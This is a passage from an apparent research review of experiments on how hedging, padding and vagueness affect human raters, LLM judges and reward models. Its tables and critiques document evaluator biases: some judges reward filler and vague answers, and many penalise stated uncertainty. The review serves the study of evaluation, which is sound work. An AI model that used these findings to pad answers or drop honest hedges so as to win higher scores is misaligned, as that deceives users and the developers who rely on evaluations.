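Two newer experiments test related ways of communicating uncertainty, though neither repeats Kim and colleagues' comparison of phrases. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The 384 participants who saw it reported less trust than the 116 who didn't (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale), a moderate effect. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI. The drop in trust fits the earlier results, but a general warning about AI, unlike a hedge on one answer, can't help the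 reader identify which answer to check.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information at different levels of detail. Uncertainty information about individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often overall but did not make them better at detecting errors. Uncertainty information about the whole output reduced people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw uncertainty information about the relations within an answer did fewer web searches and clicked fewer links, perhaps because they treated it as a substitute for checking. In contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants reported searching more after a first-person hedge. Displaying doubt therefore does not necessarily make people more careful.

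### "One could argue"

None of these experiments tested how "one could argue" affects people's ratings of AI answers. Kim and colleagues' impersonal hedges are grammatically similar, but "It's not clear, but it seems like" expresses doubt openly, while "one could argue" leaves it unclear whether the writer has any doubt.

The nearest evidence comes from Oba and Berger, who asked 400 people to imagine shopping for a product and reading someone's comment about it. Some read "Arguably, this would be an excellent blender" (or whichever product they were most likely to buy), and others read "I'd argue this would be an excellent blender". A second pair of comments used "It feels like" and "It feels to me like". Across both pairs, the personal versions ("I'd argue" and "It feels to me like") scored 4.86 for persuasion on a seven-point scale, and the impersonal ones scored 4.38. The speaker also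 sounded more confident to readers in the personal versions, by almost a full point. The experiment had no unhedged comment, so we can't tell from it whether "arguably" is worse than no hedge.

This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' if readers respond to whatever the speaker commits to. "I" made a comment more persuasive here, where "I'd argue" committed the speaker to the claim. It went with less desire to use the system in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where "I'm not sure" committed the speaker to the doubt.

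On that reading, "one could argue" would probably score below both "I'd argue" and a plain statement, because it commits nobody to the claim. This guess is based on product advice given by people, and readers may not expect a chatbot to have its own opinions. A direct test would ask people to rate the same answer with each phrase and with neither.

### Factual and contested questions

The experiments by Kim and colleagues and the trivia game used questions with one right answer, where a hedge is useful only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. On a question with no single right answer, such as "Should the voting age be 16?", a reader may want to know the main positions and why people hold them. A balanced answer could then be more helpful than a confident verdict, even a well-argued one.

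An answer can be balanced without hedging. "Supporters say that 16-year-olds work and pay tax; opponents say that most still depend on their parents" covers both sides and contains no hedge. "One could argue that the voting age should be 16" is hedged, but it covers only one side and gives no reason for it. If people preferred a hedged answer to such a question, they might be responding to a second point of view that came with the hedge, rather than to the hedge itself.

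There is little evidence on contested questions. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, report that hedging has contrasting effects on objective and subjective argument quality, so the result may depend on what raters are judging. Oba and Berger tested recommendations, which are also matters of opinion, and found that "I believe" did as well as a plain statement. But saying whether an article is worth reading is very different from arguing a political question, where readers often have a side already and may welcome a hedge on the claims they reject. To separate the effect of hedging from that of balance, an experimenter would need four versions of each answer: one-sided and two-sided, each with and without the hedge.

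## Do automated evaluators reward padding?

Some automated evaluators reward padding, while others ignore it or mark it down. In a small 2023 test, two of three LLM judges almost always preferred an answer that repeated itself. In a 2025 experiment, some judges still leaned towards filler, and others showed no clear preference. Among reward models, one older model strongly favours long maths solutions, but newer ones mark them down and sometimes give a shorter solution the higher score even though it is wrong.

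### Answers that repeat themselves

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLM judges notice padding. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it called the padded answer better than the original.

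GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges could declare a tie, and all three did when comparing two identical answers. GPT-4 had written the reworded lists, so any preference for its own text would have made it favour the padded versions.

The test used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could be between about 1% and 28%. The padding was also unusually easy to spot because a whole list appeared twice in a row, while most padding is spread more thinly through an answer.

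In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested subtler padding on six judges. They collected 500 questions, mostly in maths and science, each with a better and a worse answer. A language model was told to lengthen one answer in each pair without going beyond what that answer already covered. The judges kept between 88.4% and 97.7% of their original verdicts. Because judges occasionally give different verdicts on the same pair, the researchers also ran the original pairs twice. After allowing for this variation, lengthening an answer changed about 2% of the verdicts from GPT-4o and 11% of those from Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba.

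These effects are small partly because one answer in each pair was clearly better, so padding had to outweigh the difference in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest the same reason why most of the biases they tested had less effect on factual questions than on other kinds. The figures also don't show whether verdicts changed because judges favoured the extra length or because they penalised it. In further tests, some judges turned against very wordy answers and others favoured them. Tone may also have affected the verdicts. In one example, the lengthened answer to a vector calculation includes "ya know?" and "So yeah", which a judge could reasonably mark down whatever the answer's length.

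### Length and information

A longer answer usually contains more information, and a judge that wants information will often choose it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this explains most of the apparent preference for length. They divide an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

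Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much the answer contains that can't be predicted from the question. Repeating a sentence adds almost no information mass, because the repetition is predictable.

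The padded Suez Canal answer from the first section is as correct as the plain one and adds only that the canal is well known and has a long and interesting history. These additions barely raise its information mass, and its roundabout wording may make it slightly less desirable. On this account, automated evaluators should rate the two answers about equally or slightly prefer the plain one. An answer that added that the canal took ten years to build and links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea should beat both.

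The prediction is less clear for an answer that adds true but irrelevant facts, such as the opening date of the Panama Canal. Those facts raise information mass and lower desirability. The formula has no weights for the two parts, so it doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Hu and colleagues tested the account on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that developers use to compare models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 wrote both ordinary and altered answers, then judged them against each other. Answers repeated three times in a row won fewer than half of their comparisons with the single copies. Answers that GPT-4 had written to be long and full of broad, unrelated details also lost most of the time. Both results fit the idea that GPT-4 did not reward length as such.

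Useful detail had the opposite effect from padding. When GPT-4 compared answers with ordinary ones, those written to a prompt asking for comprehensive coverage won 65.8% of the time, and those written to a prompt asking for only the most crucial points won 16.0%. When people compared the same kinds of answer, the detailed ones won 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. The gap was about 50 percentage points for both GPT-4 and people, so GPT-4's preference for length on these answers looks much like the human one.

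GPT-4 did not always choose the same answer as people. When an instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one because the question didn't need so much discussion. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's choice to the longer answer's greater information mass.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's rejection of long answers full of unrelated details. Perhaps GPT-4 detected obvious digressions but favoured general remarks about context and nuance because they look like reasoning. The explanation fits either result, since a long answer's win can be attributed to its information and its loss to low desirability. Testing it would require measuring each answer's desirability separately and predicting the winner in advance.

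Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but by their account the detailed answers also contained more information, so the higher scores may have been justified. For nine of the ten models, the average score differed more between concise and ordinary answers than between ordinary and detailed ones, possibly because the ordinary answers already covered most of what the models reward.

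### Filler and missing content

A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to their length or to their content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran two tests on five LLM judges between April and June 2025 to distinguish these explanations.

In the filler test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions, then expanded each answer without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. In the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182 by removing everything after a certain sentence. A judge that scored only on length would choose the longer answer in both tests, while one that scored only on content would choose it only in the truncation test, where it is more complete.

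The filler test score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means the judge chose longer and shorter answers equally often, and +1 means it always chose the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (filler test) | Chose the complete answer (truncation test) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
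| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, whereas Claude and GPT-4o penalise filler but still reward completeness. The evidence that the first three favour length is fairly good, at least for Llama and Gemini Pro. If Llama declared no ties, it chose the longer answer in 36 of the 50 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. "Regardless of quality" is an overstatement, though, because no pair contained both a long, bad answer and a short, good one.

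The evidence that Claude and GPT-4o penalise filler is weaker. If Claude declared no ties, it chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times. A judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Ties would make the evidence somewhat stronger, but 50 pairs are too few to distinguish a mild preference against filler from no preference. The truncation test does rule out the possibility that these two judges simply prefer short answers.

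The filler test is also flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. The results still measure a preference for longer answers, since Soumik scored every pair by actual length. A summary in the paper also states that all five judges preferred concise answers, but the corrected scores in the table contradict this.

The instructions to the judge made a large difference. The scores above come from a minimal prompt. When Soumik told the judges to analyse the answers step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A longer prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and separate marks for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. With that prompt, all five judges favoured the longer answer, with scores from +0.14 for Claude to +0.56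 for Llama. Asking a judge to mark completeness and depth may well encourage it to give credit for length. This can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step analysis alone changed GPT-4o's score.

Formatting can also make a judge seem to prefer longer answers. On a similar scale, Claude scored +0.68 for preferring answers with headings, lists and bold text to plain prose with the same content. Long chatbot answers often have this formatting, so in ordinary use Claude could choose the longer answer quite often without rewarding padding.

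*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a more recent and much larger comparison, appears to contradict these results. Among its 21 judges, the highest verbosity bias is 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges are below 0.005. These numbers come from a different measure, so they can't be compared directly with Llama's +0.44. They also depend on a single judging prompt and on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The paper warns against assuming that verbosity bias has disappeared in other settings.

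Both sets of results could be correct. Answers to MT-Bench questions normally come from different models and differ in quality, so a judge can base its choice on quality rather than length. In the filler test, the two answers had nearly the same content, so even a slight preference for length could decide the verdict. Such a bias would matter most when developers compare models of similar ability.

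### Long solutions to maths problems

Maths problems make it easier to separate length from quality, because a solution can be three times as long and still reach the same answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used maths problems to test five reward models.

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Their developers trained them the same way but started from different language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Qwen3 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The Llama version led the rankings on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, when the researchers wrote their paper. The fourth model, from the research institute AllenAI, also starts from Llama 3.1 and ranked close to the top. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model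 DeBERTa.

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. For each one, the researchers had a small Llama model attempt a solution 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The rewritten versions averaged 477 words.

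Each reward model scored all three solutions. The table shows how often each model scored the ordinary-length correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it did the same for the long correct solution.

| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
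| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

A reward model that scored only correctness would have the same figure in both columns. When the solutions were of similar length, DeBERTa preferred the correct one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its success with the long versions probably reflects their length rather than any understanding of the maths. If so, a long wrong solution would also have beaten a short correct one, but the researchers didn't include long wrong solutions.

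The four newer models did the opposite and penalized length. AllenAI's model preferred the incorrect solution in 18.8% of pairs when the correct one was of ordinary length and in 43.8% when the correct one was long. All four models still chose the long correct solution in most pairs.

The developers of the newer models had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for wordy answers. Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect. This is plausible, but they didn't compare each model with a version trained on unselected data, so other differences in training could be responsible.

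The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and extra context, which a struggling pupil might welcome, so the long solutions weren't pure padding either. Rewriting could also have made the solutions worse, such as by introducing a mistake in the working or making the important steps harder to find, and a reward model should score a solution lower for those faults. A stricter test would leave the original working unchanged and add sentences that repeat earlier ones.

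### When newer reward models still prefer length

On the varied questions in RewardBench2, Fein and colleagues found that all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, including the newer models that penalised length elsewhere. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Much of a correlation between length and score can come from differences between questions, because some questions both call for long answers and get high scores. Another experiment used 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidate answers to each. The absolute value of the correlation, averaged across the five models, was 0.32 when all the answers were pooled but 0.10 among answers to the same prompt.

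Within prompts, the correlation between length and score was strongest for DeBERTa (+0.17). It was weaker for the three Skywork models (+0.07 to +0.13) and slightly negative for AllenAI's model (−0.06). The Skywork models gave long maths solutions lower scores but gave longer answers to general requests slightly higher ones. This may be because a maths solution is complete once it reaches the answer, while advice can usually include another useful point. None of these answers were matched for content, so the small positive correlations could reflect better answers as well as a preference for length.

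### Are automated evaluators worse than people?

The results of Soumik's filler test can be roughly compared with those of the trial by Goldberg and colleagues, in which people scored padded peer reviews. Padding made the texts about 2.8 times as long in both experiments. In the peer-review trial, the padded review got the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Counted the same way, the longer answer in Soumik's test won 72% of the time with Llama as the judge, 70% with Gemini Pro, 62% with Gemini Flash, 48% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude.

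By this rough comparison, some LLM judges reward padding about as much as people do or slightly more, and others reward it less. An important weakness is that Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators each read only one version of a review, while the LLM judges saw both answers together. Seeing both should make padding easier to notice, so Llama and Gemini Pro might have favored the longer answers more strongly if they had scored each one alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs allow a closer comparison with people. Automated evaluators preferred the longer version in 60.1% of those pairs.

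Newer LLM judges seem to resist padding better in some cases. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 nearly always preferred the answers padded with repeated lists, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, later models from the same two developers, showed no clear preference for filler under a minimal prompt. The tests were different, but the change is probably too large for that to explain all of it. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models of 2025, preferred longer answers almost as strongly as Llama 3.3 did.

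An evaluator's age and general ability are therefore poor guides to how it will treat padding. For the three Skywork reward models, the effect of padding even reversed between maths problems and open-ended requests. Developers need to test their own evaluator on the kind of question it will score and, if it is an LLM judge, with the exact prompt they plan to use. Otherwise the choice of judge could decide which of two similar models scores higher. A wordy model might beat a concise one when Llama 3.3 is the judge but lose to it when Claude Sonnet 4 is.

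## Do automated evaluators penalise stated uncertainty?

Many automated evaluators penalise stated uncertainty, but by very different amounts. Some LLM judges reject correct answers because they contain a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Another judge accepted almost every correct answer, hedged or not, when grading them one at a time, but nearly always chose the unhedged version when comparing the two. Reward models penalised hedging more. Across five of them, a correct answer that began "I'm not entirely sure" scored lower than a plainly worded wrong answer more than half the time.

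### What a fair evaluator would do

An evaluator can fairly prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one. Fein and colleagues propose an order in which a reward model that can do the task should rank four kinds of answer:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

On this ranking, a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer but raises the score of a wrong one by warning the reader. Suppose an unhedged correct answer scores 3, a hedged correct answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and an unhedged wrong answer 0. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is 3p without a hedge and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, with one. Hedging therefore raises the expected score when p is below 0.5.

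An evaluator that marks down hedges on both right and wrong answers removes the incentive to hedge. The unhedged version then scores higher either way, so hedging lowers a model's expected score even when the model is almost certainly wrong.

### Hedged answers scored one at a time

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to test how phrases expressing uncertainty or confidence affect LLM judges. The pointwise part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to factual questions and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a weakener (such as "I'm not sure") to one copy of each answer and a strengthener (such as "I am confident") to another. The researchers used 20 phrases of each kind, in proportion to how often language models produce them. They checked the results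 by hand and edited about 2% of them.

Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and had to say "yes" or "no" when asked if the model's answer was correct. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
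| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with such phrases. But in their separate results for the two sets of questions, it too penalises hedges slightly. Their main results seem to have swapped its figures for correct and incorrect answers, so the figures above follow the separate results.

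Hedging did not make the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3 8B became stricter with both, accepting 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 13% when they were hedged. The penalty for hedging was smaller for New Bing's correct answers, at 26 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 for GPT-4o.

Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because a few of the weakeners could change what an answer means. About 7% of the weakeners were "seems unlikely", which is closer to a denial than a hedge. Another 10% were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could take as a refusal to answer, and about 4% were "I don't know". Rejecting every answer with one of these three phrases, and treating the rest normally, would be enough to explain GPT-4o's 19-point drop on GPT-4's answers, but not Llama 3 8B's 47-point drop.

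The same phrases affected people's accuracy much less. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine people, with three marking each version against the reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy, also calculated over right and wrong answers together, fell by about ten points. The hedges did make the task a little harder for people, since agreement between them fell from 0.79 to 0.68 on Cohen's kappa. They were checking answers against a key rather than choosing the ones they liked, so the result is compatible with the mild human aversion to hedges in preference data.

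Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found almost no penalty for hedging when a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers one at a time. They used 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer in a direct and a hedged form in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 5,120 items. The hedges were mild, such as "I think" and "probably". The judge, which again had a reference answer, accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

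In Datta and Baitalik's pilot, the judge had accepted 95% of the correct direct answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When they read the errors, they found some of the templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could plausibly have misread them. The penalty disappeared after they rewrote the templates.

The repair may not explain the whole change. The pilot had only 80 items from five questions, so the two percentages correspond to 19 and 12 answers out of 20. The final version replaced the templates but also used 64 times as many items, and Datta and Baitalik don't report results for the old templates on the new questions. The final version was also very easy. A judge that is given the reference answer and is right 99.8% of the time is unlikely to change its verdict because of an "I think". EMBER used real model output, which the judges often marked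 less accurately even without a hedge, and its weakeners were stronger.

### Choosing between two answers

A pairwise test can measure whether a hedge decides between equally good answers. It can also measure a much more serious effect, which is whether a hedge can make a right answer lose to a wrong one.

Datta and Baitalik asked GPT-4o-mini which of two answers, one hedged and one direct, was more correct, and allowed it to call a tie. When both answers were correct, it chose the direct one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. But when the hedged answer was correct and the direct one was wrong, it chose the wrong answer in only two of 1,280 pairs.

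The near-unanimous result for correct pairs is partly defensible, because the direct version should win under Fein and colleagues' ranking. But the judge was asked about correctness, on which the two answers were equal, so it should have called a tie. It was able to call ties, and did so in 1,134 of the 1,280 pairs where both answers were wrong. In the other 146, it chose the direct answer 116 times and the hedged one 30 times. If a hedge on a wrong answer helps the reader, the judge should have favoured the hedged answer in those pairs.

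Datta and Baitalik don't treat the result as a general bias against hedging. The reference answers were short and direct, so the direct version looked more like them. A judge might behave differently with a long answer to an open question, which has no such format to match.

In EMBER, judges penalised hedges in correct answers far more. For the pairwise part, GPT-4o wrote a correct and a subtly wrong answer to each of 823 instructions, then added weakeners or strengtheners to one or both. The judges had to choose the correct answer without a reference and couldn't declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

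| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged | Only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% |

When only the correct answer was hedged, Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by five points, which is still far more than two errors in 1,280. When both answers were hedged, every judge's accuracy stayed within four points of its original level, which suggests that hedges mattered because only one answer had them, and not because they made the content much harder to assess.

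Lee and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to a leaderboard, with Llama 3 70B judging a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, against a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to its answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a shift of about 1.6 in the score gap. The unmatched human preference data from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues implied a gap of only about 0.18. A real leaderboard would probably move less, because real models don't hedge every answer, but a model that hedged honestly could still drop below a less accurate one.

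### Reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models they had tested for length. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", where X was a right or wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The questions came from four collections covering school maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. The reward models had no reference answer, so they could favour the right answer only if they could identify it.

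The table averages each model's results over the four collections. The last column shows how much a hedge changes the rate at which the correct answer scores above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
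| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

Under the proposed ranking, the first column of results should be well above 50%. Instead, all five models preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one in every collection, except that AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

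Fein and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of "22.6%", but their detailed figures show that they mean percentage points. The correct answer beat the wrong one about 66% of the time when neither was hedged, and about 44% of the time when only the correct one was. The hedge therefore reduced the models' accuracy by about a third in relative terms.

DeBERTa was close to guessing on these questions even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its small loss doesn't show that it treats hedged answers fairly. It also strongly favours longer answers, and the hedge adds seven words, which may have offset part of the penalty. Neither Fein and colleagues' experiment nor Datta and Baitalik's included an equally long version that expressed no doubt. EMBER's strengtheners come close to one, since they also lengthened the answers. Every judge accepted more of GPT-4's correct answers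 with a strengthener than with a weakener, so the extra words can't explain the largest penalties there.

A reward model might reasonably favour the direct version of an answer that it identifies as correct. To check this, Fein and colleagues looked separately at the questions where each model ranked the unhedged answers wrongly. There the model in effect treats the correct answer as wrong, so it should favour the hedged version. But on the maths questions, the four newer models favoured the direct version at least 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly.

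On general knowledge, some evaluators preferred the direct version of the correct answer less often when they had not ranked the answers correctly. AllenAI's model preferred it 85% of the time when its ranking was correct and 24% of the time when it wasn't. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 95% to 79%.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A sensible model would favour the high label mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between favouring that label and being able to answer was weak even for the best model, the Llama-based Skywork (0.35), and close to zero for DeBERTa. The researchers could reduce the penalty for hedges by editing the models' internal signals, so the models seem to hold some useful information about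 their own uncertainty that the penalty normally hides.

### Why the results differ

In EMBER, scoring answers one at a time did not always avoid the problem, although Datta and Baitalik's results might suggest that it would. GPT-4o lost 19 points on GPT-4's hedged answers when it scored them singly but only 5 when it compared pairs. Llama 3 70B showed the opposite pattern, losing 3 points on single answers and 16.5 in pairs. The two parts of EMBER also used different questions, and only the single-answer part supplied reference answers, so the format may not have caused either difference.

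Still, a yes-or-no verdict can hide a small preference. A judge that has high confidence in two answers will accept both, even if it prefers one. When it has to compare them, only the wording differs, so even a slight preference can decide every pair. GPT-4o-mini's 1,276 wins for the direct answer therefore show that its preference was consistent but not how strong it was. The two reversals in 1,280 suggest that it was weak, at least compared with the judge's confidence in the reference answer.

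The reference answer probably explains much of the gap between that result and the reward models' results. An evaluator that can't tell which answer is right has some reason to treat the wording as evidence, since hedged answers were right less often than confident ones in Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' tests of nine models. An evaluator that had learned this pattern would do better than chance by marking hedged answers down. The pattern doesn't hold in matched pairs, because the experimenters add the hedge whether or not the answer is right.

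This justification doesn't apply to EMBER's pointwise judges, which had the reference answer and only needed to check that the model's answer agreed with it. Two of the five still rejected many correct answers.

A reward model also combines everything that people liked in its training data into one score, rather than judging only whether an answer is correct. It could reasonably give a hedged answer a lower score for being less direct. A small penalty would rarely put a wrong answer above a right one, but in these tests hedging often lowered the score more than being wrong did.

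The judge's instructions also affect how much it penalises hedging. Lee and colleagues report that asking Llama 3 70B to reason step by step made it more robust. In the pairwise test, this cut the loss on hedged correct answers from 16.5 points to 7.7, but in the pointwise test, the loss on GPT-4's hedged correct answers grew from 3.0 points to 13.6. One possible reason for the increase is that a judge that writes out its reasoning is more likely to comment on the hedge and then count it against the answer.

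### Newer judges

Most of these evaluators are old by late-2026 standards. Datta and Baitalik published their test in July 2026, but it used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. In EMBER's pairwise results, the more capable judges were less sensitive to hedges. That gives some reason to expect current judges to be less sensitive too, but GPT-4o's pointwise results are a reason not to rely on this.

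Newer judges do resist some irrelevant cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that they hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. None of the nine biases tested concerned hedging. The closest was emotional tone, which had the strongest effect of the nine on typed decision models, cheaper judges that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone can therefore still overturn the verdicts of some recent evaluators, though stated uncertainty may affect them less.

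In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) test 18 judges, including seven that output a score as reward models do, for 12 biases. One is "assertiveness bias", which they define as favouring confident answers over hedged ones. However, their example adds "Undoubtedly" to a wrong answer and leaves the correct one plain. That kind of test measures whether emphasis helps a wrong answer, so a judge could pass it and still penalise hedges. For instance, all five of EMBER's judges were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer when it had a strengthener, but marked down correct answers that had a weakener.

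## Do vague answers beat specific ones?

Some automated evaluators favor vague answers. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, four reward models scored the vague version of an answer higher about 61% of the time, while human raters mostly chose the specific one. However, all the questions were about a single research field, and the human raters were three of the researchers who ran the experiment.

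### How the experiment worked

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features common in model answers: length, structure (lists where prose would do), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion an answer could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

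The questions used to test vagueness were about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. People had written 78 of them for an existing dataset, and the researchers generated another 22 on similar topics. They chose scientific questions because these need detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would be a clear flaw.

GPT-4o answered every question and then rewrote each answer twice. For the vague version, it was instructed to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" because it touches briefly on many aspects, without enough detail about any of them. It was then given the vague version and instructed to write a more concrete one of about the same length, with more depth on the most relevant aspect. The evaluators compared these two rewrites.

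The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The three LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ties were allowed, and each verdict came before its explanation.

### What reward models and people preferred

The table shows how often reward models and people chose the version with more of each feature. The last column counts the pairs on which all three raters chose the same answer, out of those on which at least two did. These counts follow from the agreement rates Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

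| Feature | Reward models | People | Unanimous human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 40 of 95 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | probably a quarter or less | 56 of 98 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |

The human figure for vagueness is an estimate. The gap between reward models and people averaged 20.5 percentage points over the five features, or 102.5 points in total. The gap was about 26 points each for length and jargon and almost zero for structure, which leaves about 50 points for vagueness and sycophancy together. Since the sycophancy gap was small, vagueness must account for most of those points.

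On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was 12.6% for structure but above 50% for vagueness and jargon, about what random choices would produce. Jargon barely affected the reward models' scores, though people clearly disliked it. For vagueness, the models tended to give the higher score to the version that people rejected.

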